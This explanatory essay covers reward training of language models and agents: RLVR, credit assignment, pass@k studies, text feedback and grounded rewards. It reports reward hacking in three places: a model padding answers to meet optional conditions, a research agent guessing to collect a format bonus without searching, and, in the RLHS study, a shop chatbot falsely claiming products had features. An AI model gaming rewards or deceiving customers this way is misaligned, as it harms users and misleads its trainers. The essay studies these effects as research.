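Some rewards fall between RLHF and RLVR. To train their model to follow instructions, Chang and colleagues listed the conditions that each response had to meet. A program checked whether a response had exactly three paragraphs, for example, and a language model judged whether it avoided shellfish for a user who had mentioned an allergy. The reward was positive only if the response met every condition. When the team also listed optional conditions, about ten per prompt, the model learned to write long, repetitive responses that covered as many of them as possible.

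In single-answer RLVR, the model cannot respond to the result of the check. If its code crashes when the checker runs it, the model never sees the error message. Training uses the reward to update the model's parameters, then moves on to another problem.

### Acting many times before the reward

In multi-step agent training, the model does see what happens. Cursor's model Composer 2 starts with a task, such as a short bug report, and a codebase on an isolated computer. It might first run the tests, read the output, open a file, change a line and run the tests again. If $x$ is the task, $a_1$ to $a_k$ are the model's actions so far, and $o_1$ to $o_k$ are what the computer returned after each one, the probability of each possible next action depends on all of them:

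$$\pi_\theta(\text{next action} \mid x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_k, o_k)$$

The second test output depends on the line the model changed, so it is a consequence of the model's action. When the attempt ends, Cursor scores the code mainly for quality and correctness, compares the attempt with others at the same task, and adjusts the model's parameters much as in RLVR. Cursor also derives rewards from live users' reactions.

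Chang and colleagues trained three kinds of agent one after another:

- **A general tool user.** A task might be to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks in a simulated music service. The model has about 35 tools that read or change a database, and a program finally checks whether the database is in the right state.
- **A programmer.** The model's only tool is a command line, on which it may run hundreds of commands. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise.
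- **A researcher.** The model can search the web, read pages and run short calculations, up to 100 times in all. Another language model then scores its answer between 0 and 1.

The team at first gave the research agent a small bonus for answering in the correct format, and the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching. They then removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. They had also dropped questions that the model could answer from memory.

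Other teams use similar procedures. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes training a model to operate office programs, an image editor and other software. The model makes eight attempts at each task, with 96 environments running at once, and receives a reward of +1 for success or −1 for failure, with small adjustments. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that practise in more than 150 kinds of simulated online service. Their reward depends partly on the final state of the database and partly on whether a judge thinks the result is what the user wanted.

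Such practice takes a lot of computing power, because every attempt needs its own computer. Chang and colleagues trained the programming agent on only about 4,000 tasks and stopped because they ran out of computing time, not because the agent had stopped improving. Long tasks can also produce more text than a model can read at once. Composer 2 handles this by summarizing its work and continuing from the summary. Training applies the final reward to the summaries too, so summaries that lose important information become less likely.

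An agent reads the results of its actions, but training usually doesn't teach it to predict them. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) "masks" the tool outputs, so the model uses them as input but only its own tokens count in training. Sutton wants an agent's world model to learn from everything the agent senses, but masking leaves most of that out. The model may still learn indirectly what its commands do, because knowing this helps it choose good ones. The theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests that it would have to learn this to become good enough at a wide range of long tasks.

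### Finding the actions that mattered

A reward at the end doesn't show which earlier actions led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. GRPO does little to solve it, since it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a correct proof includes a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. This effect partly averages out over many attempts, because detours also appear in failed proofs.

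Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on this problem and argues that it gets much harder with agents. A response to an easy mathematics problem may have 500 tokens, and a response to a hard one over 30,000. An agent may take 10 to 100 turns or more and often uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. If it ruins a task at turn 3, dozens of sensible later actions get the same penalty as the mistake.

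Assigning credit to a step means estimating its causal effect, or how the outcome would have changed if the agent had done something else at that point. The surest way to estimate this is to return to the same state and try both actions. This is fairly easy within a written answer, because the state is only the text so far. *VinePPO* estimates how likely a partial solution is to succeed by having the model finish it several times. If 2 in 10 continuations succeed when started just before a step and 7 in 10 succeed when started just after it, the step gets credit of about 0.5. When an agent acts in an external environment, the whole environment has to be restored, which is possible with a saved copy of a virtual computer but not with a public website.

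Zhang shows that records alone may not be enough even to tell whether an action helped or harmed. An agent might buy things online, paying by card in half the shops and by invoice in the rest, and always succeed. The methods a shop accepts affect the agent's choice, but, as with the tomatoes, this influence is missing from the record, which includes only the choice and the result. Every shop might accept cards and only half accept invoices, or every shop might accept invoices and only half accept cards. Both possibilities fit the record, but paying by card would work better on average than paying by invoice in the first case and worse in the second.

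Trainers therefore often settle for estimates. InstructGPT used a value function, as temporal difference learning does. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes an agent that also gets rewards for intermediate progress. These rewards are most useful when attempts fail, because they rank the failed attempts by how close they came to success.

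### How much a pass or a fail tells the learner

Even if credit went to exactly the right action, one pass or fail contains little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the result provides on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, 0.81 when it is 25%, and only 0.08 when it is 1%. At 1%, a success is surprising and worth 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure is worth about 0.01 bits because the learner could have expected it.

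Text prediction provides much more information than reward does. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord notes that picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already guess a good deal about the next token, so he estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. DeepSeek-R1 used about 23,000 tokens on each problem from one mathematics competition. At a 1% pass rate, the reward for an attempt of that length provides 0.08 bits, whereas 23,000 tokens of ordinary text would provide about 69,000.

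For tasks that take a million tokens, Ord estimates the difference at roughly a factor of a million. He stresses that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Giving credit for partial success can raise the limit for reward training. Information also varies in value. The exact wording of a hasty internet comment, for example, is of little use.

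Reward training can bring strong gains in as few as ten updates, although it provides little information per token. Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) attributes this to the relevance of that information, all of which concerns success at the task, while most of the information in text concerns other things.

As evidence, Millidge points out that reward training works better than repeatedly imitating the model's own successful attempts, although imitation gives a signal on every token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those attempts itself. The only new information in them is that they succeeded, which the reward also provides. Imitating successes also ignores the failures. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why a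 similar method did worse in its experiments.

The two accounts are compatible. Millidge accepts that a few bits can only move a model a short way from where it started, and that nobody could teach a model language from scratch this way. When tasks are too different from anything in ordinary text, developers first train the model to predict examples of similar behaviour. This step, called mid-training, is meant to raise the success rate enough for rewards to be informative.

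### Learning from written feedback

An error message can contain much more information than a reward of 0. Agents already read such messages during a task, but using one to fix an attempt does not by itself improve the first attempt at the next task. Song and colleagues trained models to answer, read a critique and answer again, and rewarded both answers. The second answers improved, but the first ones hardly did.

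The solution was to train the model to give its corrected second answer directly from the original prompt, without the critique. This method compares each second answer's reward with the average reward of the first answers. If it compared second answers with one another, the model would learn nothing whenever the critiques worked so well that every second answer was correct. The method beat ordinary GRPO on logic puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

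Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback to find the faulty part of the original attempt. Suppose that a program crashes because it divides by zero on line 73. The same model reads the problem and the error message, and then goes through its old code token by token, computing how likely it would now be to write each one. If $f$ is the feedback, the advantage of a token is

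$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the message lowers the probability of the faulty token from 0.6 to 0.15, that token's advantage is −1.39. If it raises the probability of an alternative from 0.1 to 0.7, the alternative's advantage is +1.95, even though the model never wrote it. Tokens that the message doesn't affect have an advantage of about zero. The training signal thus comes from the model's own probabilities, and a single failure can produce a different signal for every token.

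On programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final result. The model can also learn from a problem it has not yet solved, when GRPO would provide no signal. The method requires a model that can interpret the feedback, and Hübotter and colleagues found larger gains with larger models.

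Companies also use this approach. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an agent that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets the message "Tool not found", and continues. One bad call among hundreds of good ones barely affects the final reward. In training, Cursor therefore inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and computes the model's probabilities with the hint. It then trains the model towards those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only.

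Extra feedback can make results worse. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested a version of Hübotter and colleagues' method on writing fast code for graphics chips. The model scored 26.3% when it was given the results of running the code as feedback, and 30.4% when it wasn't. The suggested reason is that these tasks already had detailed rewards, which left little for the feedback to add. The source of the feedback also matters. In the experiments in *MulFeRL* (2026), GPT-4o writes the critiques, so the learner may also be picking up some of GPT-4o's knowledge.

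Song and colleagues also trained the model to predict the critique, which again beat ordinary GRPO. This trains the model to predict the response to its own action, which agent training does not do when it masks tool outputs. It is a small step towards the world model that Sutton wants, but the model learns to predict a judge's opinion of its answer, not what would happen if somebody used the answer.

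## What reward training adds to a model that has learned from text

Nearly all strong language models have had both pretraining and reward training, so their results alone don't show how much each contributed. Researchers try to separate their effects by comparing a model before and after reward training. Much of the interest in this comparison comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof, two systems that practised with an automatic checker.

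### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RLVR without first showing it any worked solutions. A program rewarded correct answers in the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its responses grew much longer, and it began to go back over its own steps, although the program did not specifically reward this. Its responses also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek gave the later model R1 several thousand worked examples before its reward training.

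However, R1-Zero started from a network that DeepSeek had already pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This network got 15.6% of answers right before reward training, so it would soon earn some rewards.

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It too began as a pretrained language model. Silver and Sutton write that after seeing about 100,000 human proofs, it generated about 100 million more using the proof checker. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, during which AlphaProof kept training on variations of the problem.

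In both cases, practice greatly improved a model that had already learned from text. Practice may have taught these models to solve new kinds of problems, or made them better at using what they had already learned.

### Allowing many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), tried to tell these possibilities apart by giving each model many attempts at every problem. The measure is called pass@k. A problem counts as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, so if a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

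$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model (the model before reward training) solves one 30% of the time and the other 2%. After reward training, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time but never solves the harder one.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
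| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The reward-trained model is much better than the base model when each gets one attempt per problem. But the base model can solve more of the problems when given more attempts, and it starts to do better than the trained model at seven attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In another experiment, reward training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could solve.

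Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the models could solve, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The pattern was the same for programs, which are very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Distillation, in which a model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise the whole pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, whereas distillation can give it new ones.

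How much this conclusion matters depends on what counts as an ability. A model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot recognise the right answer. Reliability also matters more in long tasks. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, an agent that gets each step right half the time completes about one attempt in a thousand, while an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 60% of its attempts. Reward training could therefore make a long task practical without teaching the model any new steps.

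### Longer training and better tests

In *ProRL* (2025), an early reply, researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model solved some tasks that its base model had failed on every attempt, and the gains in pass@k were largest where the base model had been weak. The researchers suggested that earlier studies had stopped training too soon.

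Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, examined whether the base models' lead was real. Responses usually have a length limit, and an unfinished response counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for a trained version. On the same 1,000 problems, the base model never overtook the trained one with this limit, but it clearly did with a limit of 32,000. Of nine published models tested with ordinary limits, only one was reliably overtaken by its base model, and only narrowly. That result did not hold after a correction for multiple comparisons.

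Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition mathematics problems with the longer limit. The two with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. One of them was the ProRL model, which had gained on other tasks. The two with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss in up to 128 attempts.

Most hard problems became easier after training, and the losses came from only 2–3% of the problems. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the ProRL model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On problems like the second, trained models usually wrote a complete response but kept arriving at the same wrong answer.

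*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the problems a model is most at risk of losing the ability to solve are those the base model solves only occasionally. This is probably because most groups of attempts at such a problem contain no success, so training rarely reinforces the correct answer, while training on other problems changes the model's habits. Gains and losses can also offset each other in the total number of solvable problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

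Studies from autumn 2026 still mostly find that reward training improves reliability. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the reasoning models they had started from, and divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- **Finishing:** the model answers before it runs out of tokens.
- **Reliability:** its finished answers are right more often.
- **Reach:** it solves problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus any that the starting model solves and it does not.

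With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting models had enough tokens to finish, the gain was mostly in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. All 20 trained models started from models that already reasoned at length, so the study does not show what reward training does at earlier stages.

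*What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reports that reward training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

### A small number of decisions

Researchers can also study what reward training contributes by substituting some of the trained model's tokens for the base model's. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the reward-trained version's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. The tokens differed at only about 4% of positions, yet the substitutions raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained version's 19.3%.

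Part of the gain came from the word "Alright", which the trained model always used to begin its answers. Making the base model begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%, a rise of about a third of the full improvement. The word may steer the model towards a style of writing in which people work through problems carefully.

The other borrowed tokens are harder to interpret. A few tokens can contain a lot of skill, so the fact that they made up very little of the text doesn't show that the base model already knew nearly everything. An ordinary chess player who got a grandmaster's advice on two critical moves would play a much better game, but it would be odd to say the player had known how to win all along. Each borrowed token also changed what the base model wrote next, and its solutions became almost twice as long.

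The mixture kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of them, compared with 61.4% for the trained version. Higher accuracy therefore does not seem to require losing variety, although the mixture has to run both models at every step.

### Practice at an earlier stage or with tools

Reward training may add more when a model has not already studied solutions. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested models taken from partway through pretraining. When models first imitated correct solutions to a set of questions, reward training on those questions improved pass@1 but did little for larger numbers of attempts. Models that went straight to reward training improved on both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that models that have already seen the solutions have less to discover.

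This is compatible with the results of Chen Yang, who also ran controlled experiments with a base model. All four reward-trained versions fell behind the base model, but only at around 200 attempts, far more than 32, and they stayed behind up to 4,096 attempts. A version that learned from worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that reward training can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows, as long as the reward is correct and frequent enough to guide the model to that behaviour.

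Learning from good demonstrations can be far quicker than trial and error. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a model on diagnosing simulated faults in the training of AI models. Imitating 1,200 correct solutions raised its score on hard cases from 0.31 to 0.79 out of 1. A short pilot of reward training without demonstrations did not raise the score. Sixty steps of reward training after the demonstrations made no detectable difference on similar faults and added only 0.33 points out of 100 on less familiar ones. Longer reward training might have achieved more.

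Practice could help more on tasks with several actions, because an agent that uses one result to choose its next action can do things that no number of isolated guesses would achieve. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it must first search for the director's name. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) with 100 questions that each needed two searches in sequence. With 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the agent with reward training solved 81 questions, the base agent 77, and an agent trained to imitate expert searches 73.

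This is thin evidence that practice extends what agents can do, though Zhai and colleagues present it as proof. The trained and base agents got different results on six questions, and the trained agent solved five of them. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The advantage over imitation is more convincing. The reward-trained agent and the imitator got different results on ten questions, and the reward-trained agent solved nine of them, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Both had trained on the same 200 questions, so the difference probably came from how they learned.

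### Learning from outcomes without a reward

Reward training gives a model practice and a score. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), by researchers at Meta, Ohio State University and elsewhere, shows what an agent can learn from practice without the score. The researchers started with recordings of an expert using websites and other digital environments. At each point in a recording, the agent tried several actions of its own, and the researchers saved how the environment responded.

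The agent learned from these outcomes in two ways. In one, it learned to predict what would follow each action and then learned to imitate the expert. For instance, it would learn that entering a past date on a travel site leads to an error message. In the other, it compared the results of its own actions with the result of the expert's and wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trained on the explanation together with the expert's action.

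Neither method used a reward. Across eight environments, the two methods raised the success rate by an average of 9.6 percentage points over imitation alone. In a simulated online shop, agents trained with them on an eighth of the demonstrations did better than agents trained by imitation alone on all of them. Agents that first learned from this experience also did better after reward training, in environments where a reward was available.

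The gain must have come from observing outcomes, since the agents had no score to learn from. The prediction method is close to the world model that Sutton wants. But the agents still needed an expert to show them which outcomes to aim for. Without a reward or a demonstration, an agent could learn what each button does but would have no basis for choosing between them.

### Evidence from pretraining

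Another kind of evidence is how well models predict text before any reward training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other methods are only "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining creates. He published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models to show how it has changed. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, so a lower loss means better predictions (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

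overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. The test text came from OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

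Models therefore improved at prediction and mathematics at about the same time, which supports Pachocki's view. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training gives it access to that knowledge.

In the same data, models with similar losses can differ widely in capability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason before answering. Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The two had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

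Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares publicly available reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. It estimates that capability among these models has risen 52% as fast as among the best public models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On this estimate, about half of recent progress came from something that pretraining loss does not measure.

Reward training does not account for all of that half. Developers also train models to imitate worked solutions and let them write more before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. Three of Epoch's four measures of progress sped up around then. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent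 reward training has not focused on that kind of task, so the pattern is what we would expect if reward training mainly improved the kinds of task that models practised.

A lower loss also does not always bring a matching gain in ability. In 2026, the rise in general capability indexes did not speed up as sharply as the loss fell. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR that models differ in how much writing many tokens helps them. If so, a model could get better at predicting the next token without improving as much at long chains of reasoning.

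Learning from text also overlaps with learning from practice. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and datasets of different years. From 2019 to 2025, better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation would have, and better model designs helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Some of the newer data may be solutions that people or other models found by trial and error.

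### New mathematics in 2026

Silver and Sutton doubted that imitation alone could take a machine beyond human knowledge. In mathematics, models that began by imitating human text have now gone beyond human knowledge. In July 2026, Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* discussed a counterexample that mathematicians had found with Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture was that if a system of polynomials has a determinant of partial derivatives that is a nonzero constant, another system of polynomials can undo it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.

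In October, an internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves up to three variables. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's models also refuted the hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof.

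Many published results had relied on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. A model that could only repeat what people would say would probably have relied on it too. These discoveries are therefore evidence against Sutton's claim that imitation is the wrong place to start, at least in mathematics.

They don't show where the ability came from. Tao remarked that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Because verification is quick, a system can make many attempts and recognise a success. But there are so many possible formulas that something must have directed the search towards promising ones. Pretraining could have done this by teaching the model what mathematicians have tried, and reward training by teaching it which lines of attack tend to work. The model might also have learned much of what it needed during the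 search, from its failed attempts.

OpenAI's figure of 0.76 suggests that better pretraining helped its models reach this level, but it describes a model before reward training, not the one that wrote the proofs. A direct test would give the pretrained version the same problems, checker and amount of computation. If it eventually found the same results, reward training would have saved time. Otherwise, reward training would have supplied something that the text had not.

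## Whether text feedback counts as a real consequence

A model receives an error message or a reward of 0 when a proof checker rejects its proof, whereas a child who touches a hot stove gets burned. One could argue that only the child has faced a real consequence, because the model has just received more text.

The error message is a consequence in the broad sense, because the model's own action caused it. But so is a high score from a rater who skimmed the response. People who doubt that text feedback is real probably mean something stricter, and there are at least four questions they could have in mind:

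- Did the model's action cause the signal?
- Does the signal depend on what happened, and not on an opinion that somebody formed beforehand?
- Can the signal contradict what the trainers believe?
- Does the signal matter to the learner?

| Signal | Caused by the model's action? | Depends on what happened? | Can contradict the trainers? | Matters to the learner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rater's preference | Yes | No, nobody has used the response yet | Only if the rater disagrees with them | In training |
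| A learned reward model | Yes | No, it predicts raters' opinions | Seldom, and then often by mistake | In training |
| A unit test | Yes | Yes, the program runs | Yes about what the program does, no about what it should do | In training, and during the task if the model sees the result |
| A proof checker | Yes | Yes, but logic alone fixes the result | Yes | As for a unit test |
| An environment simulated by a language model | Yes | Only on what the simulator predicts | Only as far as the simulator's own knowledge goes | During the task and in training |
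| A user's report of results | Partly, since the user also acts | Yes, if the user tried the advice | Yes | In the conversation, and in training if developers use it |
| A laboratory measurement | Yes, if the model chose the experiment | Yes | Yes | During the task and in training |

All seven signals can reach a model as text, so the medium does not determine which of them are real consequences. A chemist who reads 81.4 °C on a screen also gets a string of symbols. The reading is a real consequence because the flask's temperature determined which symbols appeared.

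A rater's preference is a response to the model's own action, but the rater gives it before the action has had any outcome to judge. A laboratory report in the pretraining data does depend on what happened, and may contradict what the trainers believe, but the model did nothing to cause what it describes.

In the last column, a signal "matters" in the weak sense that it changes what the model does later. Some philosophers think the sense that counts is a stronger one, in which the signal can injure the learner, and none of the seven signals can injure the model.

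### Prejudged and grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton classify rewards by whether they depend on what happened. An expert who reads a cake recipe and scores it gives a prejudged reward, because nobody has baked the cake. Somebody who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward. If $x$ is the request, $y$ the response, and $o$ what happens when somebody acts on the response, then

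$$r_{\text{prejudged}} = g(x, y) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{grounded}} = h(o), \quad o \sim P(o \mid x, \mathrm{do}(y))$$

A reward depends on real consequences if the same response would have earned a different score had things turned out differently. An expert's score for a cake recipe doesn't meet this test if it stays the same when the cake collapses in the oven.

Both rewards come from people, and both might arrive as one typed sentence. Silver and Sutton therefore don't treat experience and human data as opposites. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience.

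Silver and Sutton argue that rewards usually limit what an agent can achieve when a rater assigns them before seeing an action's results, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that the rater undervalues. For example, an expert who has never tried beetroot in a chocolate cake may mark the recipe down, and the agent will then learn to avoid beetroot. But the limit is higher than the rater's own ability, because people can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. Swamy and colleagues explained the benefit of a reward model in the same way.

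Whether a reward is prejudged also depends on what it is supposed to measure. If a model writes a joke and the rater laughs, the laugh is the outcome, and no later event would be a better test. Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of grounded signals. The reward is prejudged when a rater has to predict a later effect, as with medical advice or a business plan.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the two kinds of feedback can differ. Customers in their simulated shop had particular needs, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the products' features. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer had decided what to buy and learned something about the result. Another language model played the customers during training. Afterwards,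 200 people tried the two versions and rated them before and after finding out whether their purchase met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $2,000 when $1,500 would have been enough scored 0.75. On average, customers of the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, and customers were pleased with it until they discovered that the claims were false.

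The outcomes in training were simulated, and the participants never owned a television. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulated outcome can work even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as the chatbot's sales talk cannot influence it. The chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes. The simulation still has to be informative, because if it randomly determined whether a television had 8K resolution, the chatbot would learn nothing about honesty from the ratings.

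Text can also carry information that a bare outcome lacks. A burn, for example, comes with no explanation of which part of the stove was hot or how long it will stay hot. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post about Silver and Sutton's proposal, compares what a programmer can learn from a failed test, an error message and a colleague. The failed test shows that something is wrong, the error message may show where, and the colleague can explain which rule to follow instead. The colleague's explanation is an opinion, but it is formed after the event.

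### Mathematics and the empirical world

Much of the evidence that language models can go beyond human knowledge comes from mathematics. But Sutton regards mathematics as computation, similar to planning. By contrast, he told Patel, "the empirical world has to be learned."

There is a real difference here. A proof checker's verdict follows from the proof and the rules of logic, so somebody with unlimited time could work it out without running the checker. No amount of thinking is enough to find the exact boiling point of a new compound if the known laws and data leave it open. In terms of uncertainty,

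$$H(\text{verdict} \mid \text{proof, rules}) = 0 \qquad\qquad H(\text{measurement} \mid \text{all that is known}) > 0$$

Nobody has unlimited time, however, so a computation can surprise people as much as an experiment can. In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne listed $2^{67} - 1$ as a prime number. In 1903 Frank Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. The rules of multiplication had always determined this, but mathematicians still learned something from Cole's result. A checker's result can likewise contradict what its trainers believe, just as a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would contradict an assumption behind many published results.

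Sutton's distinction is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a checker's feedback as unreal, but a better reason for caution about what the discoveries of 2026 imply for other subjects. A model could in principle keep learning mathematics for a century with only a proof checker, whereas learning how a new drug affects the liver would eventually require testing the drug on a real liver.

Whether software works can depend on logic alone or also on the outside world. A sorting function can be checked by logic, but whether a program can book a train ticket also depends on the railway's website, which may change. *EnvSimBench* (2026), which tests how well language models can predict an environment's response to an action, makes a similar distinction. It gives the model the environment's current state and the code that carries out the action, so in principle the model could compute the answer. According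 to the paper's introduction, success on this test must be confirmed separately for environments whose rules are implicit.

Unit tests also rely partly on a judgment made in advance, because the output really does result from running the program, but somebody has already decided which output to accept. If a programmer's test expects a bill of £10 split three ways to come to £3.33 each, a program that assigns the spare penny to someone will fail, even though the restaurant would be paid in full. Proof checkers have a milder form of this problem, because a person or another program has to write the theorem in the checker's language and may write the wrong one.

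### Practising in an environment that a language model simulates

An environment simulated by a language model seems like the least real of these sources. The agent writes an action, and a second model writes what happens next. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built such a system, called DreamGym, by training a language model on recordings of agents using websites and other environments. Given a task, the history so far and an action, the model reasons about what the action would do and then describes the next state. It gives a reward of 1 at the end if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise. It also generates harder variations of tasks that the agent sometimes fails and sometimes completes, since these are the most informative.

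The table gives the success rates of one 7-billion-parameter agent after GRPO, the group-based method of reward training.

| | 80,000 real steps | Simulator only | Simulator, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 68.3% | 72.1% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 79.8% | 71.0% | 82.4% |
| WebArena (various websites) | 6.1% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

Chen and colleagues tested three agents with two training methods. In all six combinations, agents that practised only in the simulator did worse on household tasks but better on WebArena. Training directly on WebArena is hard because there is no reliable way to reset its websites after an agent changes them.

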